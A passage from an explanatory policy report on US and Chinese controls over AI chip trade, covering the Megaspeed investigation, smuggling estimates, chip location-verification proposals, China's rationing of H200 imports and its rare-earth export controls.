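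The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases were eighteen times higher than under President Biden. The penalty comparison is hard to reconcile with the $300 million BIS fined Seagate in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, since eighteen times that one penalty would be $5.4 billion. The department didn't explain its calculation.

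### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a data-centre company based in Singapore, with subsidiaries in Malaysia. It has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) summarises.

The joint statement that the Department of Justice published on 17 November gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.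 It had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American officials saw Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the target of a Chinese spy plot. Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry. On 9 November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the directors said they had no grounds to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets.

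The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds violations through end-use checks, investigations and companies' voluntary disclosures. Penalties can be civil or criminal. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle BIS allegations that it had shipped more than 7 million hard disk drives to Huawei without a licence. In 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties over sales of chip design tools to a Chinese military university.

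On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a licence for everything subject to American export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be refused. BIS had to name each company because a rule that would extend listings to subsidiaries is not in force. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

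*Politico* reported accusations that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told AFP that it was investigating its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). When BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

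The rules largely did not cover remote use of chips in Malaysia until November 2026, so orders for Chinese companies do not prove smuggling. Prosecutors would need to show that the hardware crossed the border, or that Megaspeed was buying it for companies that needed a licence.

*The Hill* reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, while *Politico* reported only that they suspected it. Both accounts come from unnamed officials, and the government has not published the evidence. The affair does not by itself show that Jensen Huang passed on secrets or approved improper sales.

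Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025. *The New York Times* reported that Teter had indicated that Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised the contact. A Commerce official disputed that Kessler had explicitly authorised it, and said that Kessler told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book". Teter confirmed the contact when he testified to two House committees on 2 December. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Teter said he had wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could help, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

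We therefore know that Nvidia had contact with the investigators, but not what effect it had. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects press accounts in which unnamed sources say that Commerce later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. If they are right, the pause has an ordinary explanation, since agencies often hold off while a criminal case proceeds.

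BIS waited 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to list the company. Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had pressed Commerce for months to act, and Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". BIS listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open, so the investigation can't have made listing impossible, though Commerce could argue that a listing alerts suspects. Commerce could also argue that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but Nvidia's internal list did not legally bind other sellers. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told *Newsweek* that BIS should have listed Megaspeed when it began investigating.

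Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Singaporean police are still investigating Megaspeed, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

Several congressional inquiries followed:

- On 12 November, two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, told Lutnick to preserve records about Nvidia, its licences and the 25 per cent tariff, in a letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026).
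- On 18 November, a Republican chairman asked Nvidia and Commerce for briefings in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.
- On 19 November, House Democrats asked Lutnick what influence Nvidia had over the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).
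- On 2 December, Zoe Lofgren asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026).

Senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang in early December, and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December. Republicans have been among the harshest critics. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which will let them issue subpoenas.

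### Licences for five countries

Before its November 2026 rule, BIS relied only on finding individual smugglers in Southeast Asia. The rule added a licence requirement for exporters sending advanced AI chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer qualifies for an exclusion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

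The exclusion covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian telecoms company or a Japanese or French investor needs one. One practical reason for the distinction is that BIS can fine an American parent or ask it for records more easily than it can a Malaysian one. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, even those with no Chinese customers.

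BIS says that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider several consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the American export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

BIS doesn't define what counts as tolerating evasion, and none of the consequences is automatic. BIS could impose most of them under its existing powers, but import restrictions would need another law because ECRA deals with exports. The threat is probably most useful for getting local police and customs officers to help. Some governments had already begun to act. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

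Trump made the policy less clear on 20 November. He said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule contains no such ban, and Trump said he had not yet briefed his officials.

The licence requirement lets BIS review buyers before the chips are exported, which should stop some companies with empty offices. But New Matrix passed the same kind of review for H200s. The additional applications will help only if BIS has time to check them.

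### How many chips went to China

In May 2025, the month that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The court cases since then have made that position untenable, but nobody has a reliable total. The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
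| 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000 | Grunewald and Fist used reported smuggling cases and allowed for undetected ones | Nobody knows what share goes undetected |
| At least $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025 | The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews | Covers only the deals it could trace |
| About $2.5 billion of servers | Prosecutors' allegations in the Supermicro case | One alleged network, and no verdict |
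| Hundreds of thousands of chips | Accusations against Megaspeed that Inquisitr attributes to *Politico* | No published method |

An AI chip, including its share of the server, costs roughly $40,000. At that price, the *Financial Times* figure equals about 25,000 chips and the Supermicro allegation about 60,000. Both are consistent with Grunewald and Fist's median, though the periods differ.

The Megaspeed figure is harder to support. The company reportedly bought $4 billion of chips, which would be about 100,000. Only its $12 billion of orders, at about 300,000 chips, would reach "hundreds of thousands", and orders don't show that the chips were delivered. Some of the chips may also have stayed in Malaysian data centres for Chinese customers to rent. These figures can't be added together, because more than one of them may count the same servers.

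Sales data can be even more misleading. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Some commentators took the billing figure as a sign of smuggling on a huge scale, but companies often invoice through Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. Chee (2026), in *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*, notes that most of the chips billed there were for customers overseas.

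Estimates that tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year are well supported. A figure above 100,000 is plausible but depends on assumptions about undetected cases. Even 140,000 chips would be less than a sixth of the number that BIS approved for legal sale by May 2026.

### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit only a few data centres, so several members of Congress want AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require this for controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it.

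The chip wouldn't need a satellite receiver, which works poorly inside a building anyway. The most common proposal uses the time that a message takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

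Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal can have gone at most 600 kilometres each way through fibre. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the absolute limit is 900 kilometres. The chip can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

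The method works less well near China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, and ordinary network delays are long enough to hide which side of it a chip is on. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or that it has a bad connection. A chip that is offline doesn't reply at all, and anyone who extracted its secret key could answer from somewhere else. The method also wouldn't reveal who was renting the chip, which matters for the new remote-access rule.

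Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that back doors and "kill switches" in chips would be a gift to hackers. This argument is strong against a mechanism that can turn chips off remotely, but weaker against location checks, which need only a signed reply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had itself developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from network delays. But any added code that communicates with outside systems can have flaws, and a bank or a defence ministry might reasonably refuse to let its servers respond to a foreign company.

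Getting customers to trust chips that can be tracked is the harder problem. Chinese regulators cited American tracking proposals when they questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, and a legal requirement for tracking would give them another reason to tell companies to buy Huawei's processors. Customers in the Gulf or Europe might also worry that a government that can locate their chips will later ask for the power to disable them. The bill adds to this worry by asking Commerce to study further security mechanisms. Congress could reduce it by limiting the requirement to location, letting outside experts examine the code, and letting customers choose among trusted servers in several countries.

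Even with those limits, the case for location checks is fairly good. BIS would still have to investigate each failed check, but it could send its few inspectors to the sites where chips had stopped responding. The checks would also have helped detect the deception that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A dummy server can fool an inspector who is counting boxes, but it lacks the secret key needed to sign a reply.

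## How China withholds or rations approval for imported chips

For the H200s that BIS licensed in 2026, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. An American export licence does not include permission to import, as EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out. Chinese officials gave that permission slowly, in small amounts, and almost always without publishing a rule.

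### Published rules and private instructions

| Instrument | Agency | Effect | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security summons | Cyberspace Administration | The supplier must explain a suspected flaw and hand over documents | The notice and the laws behind it |
| Cybersecurity review | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying a product that fails | The rules and past results |
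| Guidance to companies | Several | Companies avoid or cancel orders | Press reports only |
| Purchase approval | NDRC | Each purchase needs permission | Press reports only |
| Customs instruction | General Administration of Customs | The chips can't cross the border | Press reports only |
| Ban in state-funded data centres | Unknown | Operators may use only Chinese AI chips | Press reports only |

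The Cyberspace Administration cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). These laws let officials summon a company when they find a significant risk. A summons is not a penalty, and the maximum fine for leaving a security flaw unrepaired was 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible amount for Nvidia.

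The real threat is that a cybersecurity review will follow. Thirteen ministries take part in the review system and can prompt a review if they believe a product may affect national security. A review of the American memory maker Micron began on 31 March 2023, and by 21 May the Cyberspace Administration had ruled that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its chips, and Geopolitechs notes that other Chinese companies became very cautious about buying them.

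The other four instruments are known only from people who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously. Even Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of governments' trade measures, relies on news reports for the import approvals of January 2026. Officials benefit from giving instructions privately because they can change them overnight and treat each company differently. Private instructions are also harder to challenge at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid import bans and quotas.

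The secrecy also makes reporting errors likely. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies to stop buying all Nvidia AI chips. The newspaper then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The order covered only one product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

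### From the H20 summons to the customs block

The Cyberspace Administration announced the summons on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government cleared the H20 for sale. Fortune (2025) reported the regulator's concern that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. In its notice, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but it gave no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control.

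Over the next few weeks, officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The wording was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Officials also told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*.

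In September the Cyberspace Administration told Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The card therefore sold badly in China partly because of this order, not only because of weak demand.

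The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres followed in the autumn. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, states that operators of projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the ban could apply widely, but Reuters' sources did not know whether it covered every province. By then Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95 per cent in 2022.

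When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, Chinese officials had to decide whether to admit a much better chip. In early January they told technology companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). The following week, as BIS was issuing its new licensing policy, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source described the restriction as "basically a ban for now", and officials did not give reasons or say how long it would last.

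### Approvals that produced no deliveries

The position seemed to change within two weeks. On 28 January, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and that other companies were queuing for later approvals (carried in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). DeepSeek had also won approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*, but Jensen Huang said Nvidia had not received any orders from these companies and that he thought China was still finalising the licences.

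A source quoted in The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* said the conditions on the approvals were too restrictive for customers to turn them into orders. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that buyers had to keep to a fixed ratio of Nvidia products to domestic chips. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, a company that bought 70,000 H200s would also have to buy 30,000 Chinese processors. Reuters reported only that officials had discussed a domestic quota, so it is unclear whether the ratio ever became a firm rule.

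In May, Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China, and Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

### The permissions of July and August 2026

On 8 July, *The Information* reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). 200,000 H200s have about the same computing power as 88,000 B200s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. A single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors.

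Press accounts describe three main terms:

- **Use.** Companies could use the H200s to train models. Officials wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible.
- **Justification.** Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, adds that it had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do.
- **Location.** Companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

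The *Financial Times* reported the third term in August, and the *Jerusalem Post*'s *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* summarises that report. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licences let them buy up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators told them they could install and use H200s in Hong Kong. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could order H200 servers again, although the NDRC still had to approve each purchase.

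Ten thousand chips are few by the standards of a large American AI company, but they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. The allowance lets a company keep developing models but is too small to serve hundreds of millions of users, which fits the instruction to use Chinese chips to serve users.

The Hong Kong concession was of limited use because the city lacks suitable data centres and spare electricity. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so if ByteDance put 90,000 chips there, they would need more than 110 megawatts, not counting cooling.

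### One shipment through both systems

Suppose Tencent wants 8,000 H200s, enough for 1,000 servers. At the price of about $27,000 a chip that Reuters reported in January, the order is worth $216 million. It would go through these steps:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence that names Tencent, and BIS approves it.
2. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sends them to the United States. A laboratory tests a sample. Customs officers collect the 25 per cent tariff, which was the reason for this detour according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). It comes to about $54 million if Nvidia declares the full price.
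3. Nvidia ships the chips to Hong Kong. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so this is already an export to China and uses up part of the licence.
4. Tencent tells Chinese officials how many chips it wants on the mainland and why, and the NDRC decides.
5. A customs agent declares the chips at the mainland border, and customs officers admit them or turn them back.

The order can stop after the third step because Hong Kong runs its own customs system, and China's import restrictions take effect only when goods cross from Hong Kong to the mainland. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore passed American export controls but not Chinese import controls.

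If the NDRC approves only 1,000 of the chips, Tencent can use the other 7,000 in Hong Kong, provided it finds a data centre with enough power. It can't pass them to another Chinese company under the same American licence, which covers only the parties it names. Sending them to its own subsidiary in Malaysia would require a separate American licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Nvidia could take the chips back, but the US government would keep the tariff. Because the US government collects the tariff before the Chinese government decides, the companies bear the risk.

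By early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Three others said that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Servers for all 600,000 would draw about 750 megawatts, as much as a large power-station unit produces, so Hong Kong is very unlikely to have the capacity to run more than a small part of the stock.

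### Figures that do not fit together

Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Very small quantity of chips, so it’s trivial". Other figures suggest much larger numbers, and some of them conflict.

| Date | H200 chips | What the figure counts | Source |
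|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 2 million | Orders from Chinese companies | The Standard |
| December 2025 | 700,000 | Nvidia's stock | The Standard |
| January 2026 | More than 400,000 | Chinese approvals for three companies | TRT World |
| May 2026 | At most about 655,000 | American licences | House committee records |
| July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | Planned Chinese approvals for all companies | The Straits Times |
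| August 2026 | About 500,000 | Nvidia's stock, built mainly for China | The Jerusalem Post |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 | Stock in Hong Kong | AsiaOne |
| November 2026 | About 10,000 each | Deliveries to several internet companies | AsiaOne |

The two sets of Chinese approvals are inconsistent. In January three companies supposedly had permission for more than twice as many chips as officials planned to allow the whole country in July. Officials probably never completed the January approvals, since the conditions were still under discussion when Reuters reported them. The January number also exceeded what the American licences allowed. By May BIS had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent 75,000 Nvidia chips each, or 225,000 in total.

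The *Financial Times* also gave a higher American limit than the House committee's records show, of up to 100,000 chips per company. BIS may have raised the limit after 11 May, when those records end, or the newspaper's sources may have rounded up.

The Hong Kong stock is the hardest figure to explain. If Kessler was right in July, almost all of the 600,000 chips arrived in less than four months, at more than 150,000 a month. Yet Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October would pay for only about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each. Nvidia itself was reportedly holding about 500,000 chips in August, and it may have moved its own stock to Hong Kong, where it would bring in no revenue until customers took it. In that case, Nvidia should have paid roughly $4 billion in tariffs on unsold chips. That seems a strange risk, because Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips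 to China* that the company was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China in late August. This makes it more likely that the 600,000 estimate is too high.

If "several" companies means three to six, between 30,000 and 60,000 H200s had reached the mainland with official approval by November. An unknown number also arrived through intermediaries.

### Prices on the mainland

By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (between $800,000 and $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server. A Reuters source said this was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

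The earlier price of about 2 million yuan was close to the roughly $300,000 that such a server costs elsewhere. In October 2025 the United States still barred H200 exports to China, and mainland buyers apparently paid little extra for smuggled machines. The price then tripled in the year the United States began to license the chip, so American policy on the H200 can't explain the rise by itself. Demand for computing power grew quickly, Chinese officials held back the legal supply, and the American smuggling cases may have made intermediaries more careful. A worldwide memory shortage also made servers more expensive.

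One quotation is weak evidence for a whole market, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. It also reports that on 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the American Entity List, named a supplier in a public tender for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The chips in the server work out at about 750,000 yuan each, partly because that price includes the rest of the machine, such as its processors, memory and networking. The tender does not show where the cards came from or whether they arrived.

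If the quoted price is roughly right, a server that costs $300,000 could sell for more than $800,000 across the Hong Kong border. The stockpile therefore tempts smugglers, and anyone who takes a server across to an unapproved buyer probably breaks both countries' rules.

### Pressure from Chinese technology companies

The December 2025 orders were worth about $54 billion at $27,000 a chip. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reports that companies requested more than twice the 200,000 chips that officials planned to allow in 2026.

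The companies mainly argued that they could not train competitive models without Nvidia's chips. Chinese laboratories increasingly use domestic chips to run models, but most still rely on Nvidia's for training, where software quality matters more and switching to another company's chips takes longer. According to The Jerusalem Post, regulators relaxed the restrictions because they worried about holding back Chinese developers competing with American ones. Yet Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had just presented a model that performed close to the leading American ones, and Alibaba and DeepSeek soon followed. Each new generation of models needs more computing power, however, so companies could still argue that they would fall behind next time.

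Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told the *South China Morning Post* that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July permissions a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

### Protection, security or bargaining

Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains most of the pattern. Officials were strictest about chips that Chinese products could replace. By January 2026 Huawei and others had processors that rivalled the H20, and the government had effectively blocked it. The H200 was still far ahead of Chinese processors, and officials let some in for training, where companies had the fewest alternatives. The data-centre ban, the reported purchase ratio and the requirement to explain why a Chinese chip would not be adequate all steer orders towards domestic suppliers.

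China's handling of the RTX Pro 5500, Nvidia's export-compliant workstation card, fits this explanation less well. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they planned to buy, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases. Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, linked the signal to a shortage of computing power for chatbots and agents. Companies want the card mainly for running models, which officials had tried to reserve for domestic chips. Officials apparently relax this protection when Chinese factories can't supply enough. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia blamed its lost sales on outdated American controls and "China's own limits on US imports".

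The evidence that Chinese officials feared tampering is mixed. American politicians had proposed tracking chips, and on 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned publicly about back doors in foreign chips. The guidance on the H20 was strictest for government and security work, which is consistent with that fear. But Chinese officials have published no proof of a flaw, and their later decisions don't suggest that they expected one in the H200. Moving a chip to Hong Kong would not remove a back door, and officials would be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent train important models on hardware that they thought an American company could read or switch off.

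Dependence on Nvidia is a better-founded worry. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and senior American officials then argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after those remarks. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia halted sales in November 2026 even though it had export licences, which gave Chinese officials another reason to distrust the supply. In practice this worry leads to the same policy as protection, because China needs a stronger Huawei to depend less on Nvidia.

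Bargaining may explain some of the timing. In September 2025, China's competition regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions of its Mellanox purchase in the same week that the Chinese and American governments held trade talks (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). The approvals of January 2026 came during Jensen Huang's visit to China, and Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) describes them as a sign of warmer relations before a visit Trump planned for April. But officials imposed the data-centre ban during a trade truce, when a bargaining tactic would have been least useful. The January approvals produced no deliveries for months, and reports on the July permissions attribute them to the shortage of computing power rather than an American concession.

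## China's own export controls and trade retaliation

Holding Nvidia's chips at the border hurts Chinese companies as well as Nvidia. China has more leverage with goods that foreign manufacturers can't easily buy elsewhere, such as refined rare earths and some very cheap car chips. Since 2020 it has built a licensing system for such exports, and parts of it closely resemble the American one.

### The legal base

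China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It brought older rules on nuclear, chemical, missile and military goods into one framework and made the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responsible for dual-use items. As in American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Article 48 gives China an explicit legal basis for reciprocal measures against a country that "abuses" export controls to harm Chinese security or interests. The American Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) has no equivalent provision.

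The State Council, China's cabinet, filled in the details with regulations on dual-use items that took effect on 1 December 2024. They set out how licensing works and let MOFCOM apply Chinese controls to foreign-made goods that contain Chinese items or were produced with Chinese technology.

MOFCOM keeps two lists of foreign organisations. The export control list is closer to the American Entity List, since it bars Chinese exporters from sending dual-use items to the companies on it. The unreliable entity list is for foreign companies that China accuses of harming its security or of cutting off Chinese firms without a commercial reason. Its penalties can go well beyond dual-use goods. For example, the 11 American organisations that China listed on 4 April 2025 could no longer trade with China or make new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity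 list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). In October 2025 MOFCOM added to the unreliable entity list TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die inside a Huawei processor.

An older system, dating from 2001, also covers know-how. MOFCOM and the science ministry publish a catalogue of technologies that companies either may not export or may export only with a licence. A revision in 2020 added recommendation algorithms, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok.

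### How a foreign buyer gets a licence

Suppose a German company makes electric motors and buys magnets containing dysprosium, a controlled rare earth, from a factory in Ningbo. The German company can't apply to MOFCOM itself and depends on its supplier to do so:

1. The German company signs a certificate saying who will use the magnets and for what. It promises not to change the use or pass the magnets on without permission.
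2. The Ningbo factory applies to MOFCOM with the certificate, the contract and a technical description.
3. MOFCOM reviews the application, consulting other agencies if necessary. It has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, but time spent on expert assessments and site visits does not count.
4. If MOFCOM agrees, the factory shows the licence to customs officers, who can still hold the shipment if they doubt the description.

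A car factory may keep only a few weeks' stock of a part, so a licence that arrives within the legal deadline can still be too late. Licence applications also give MOFCOM a detailed picture of foreign supply chains. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that officials were asking Western companies for production details and customer lists, which some of the companies regarded as trade secrets.

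MOFCOM can reduce the licensing burden with general licences, which cover repeated shipments to approved customers. It can also approve applications slowly without refusing any, which leaves buyers little to appeal against.

### Gallium and germanium

China first imposed mineral controls aimed at chips in 2023. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion lithography machines, MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in radar, radio and power chips, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared cameras.

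Customs data showed that China exported almost no gallium or germanium in August 2023, while the first applications for export licences were pending. Shipments then resumed at a lower level. The controls could not stop TSMC from making AI processors, which are made of silicon, but the optical links and power supplies in a data centre use both metals.

China added antimony to its export licensing controls in 2024, then moved from licensing to a ban. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM and listed 140 organisations, MOFCOM published Announcement No. 46. Its first clause prohibits dual-use exports to American military users. According to the summary in People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the second clause bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle"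 and tightens checks on graphite.

The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of its annual output. The metals matter a great deal to a few industries, but probably too few to make an American government change its chip policy. Traders also evaded the ban. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the months after it began, even though China had forbidden anyone in a third country to pass Chinese material on to the United States.

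### Rare earths in April and October 2025

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need these magnets, and lithography machines use magnetic motors to position wafers.

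On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. In May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. The licensing requirement was much more effective than the ban on gallium, and it led to the London agreement of June 2025, in which the United States dropped its ban on chip design software.

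On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare-earth processing equipment and technology, lithium batteries, graphite and some industrial diamonds. It also announced that it would regulate trade between other countries.

### The 0.1 per cent rule

Under the new rule, which was due to start on 1 December 2025, a company outside China would have needed MOFCOM's permission for an export to a third country in any of these cases:

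- The export was a listed foreign-made product, such as a magnet, and controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value.
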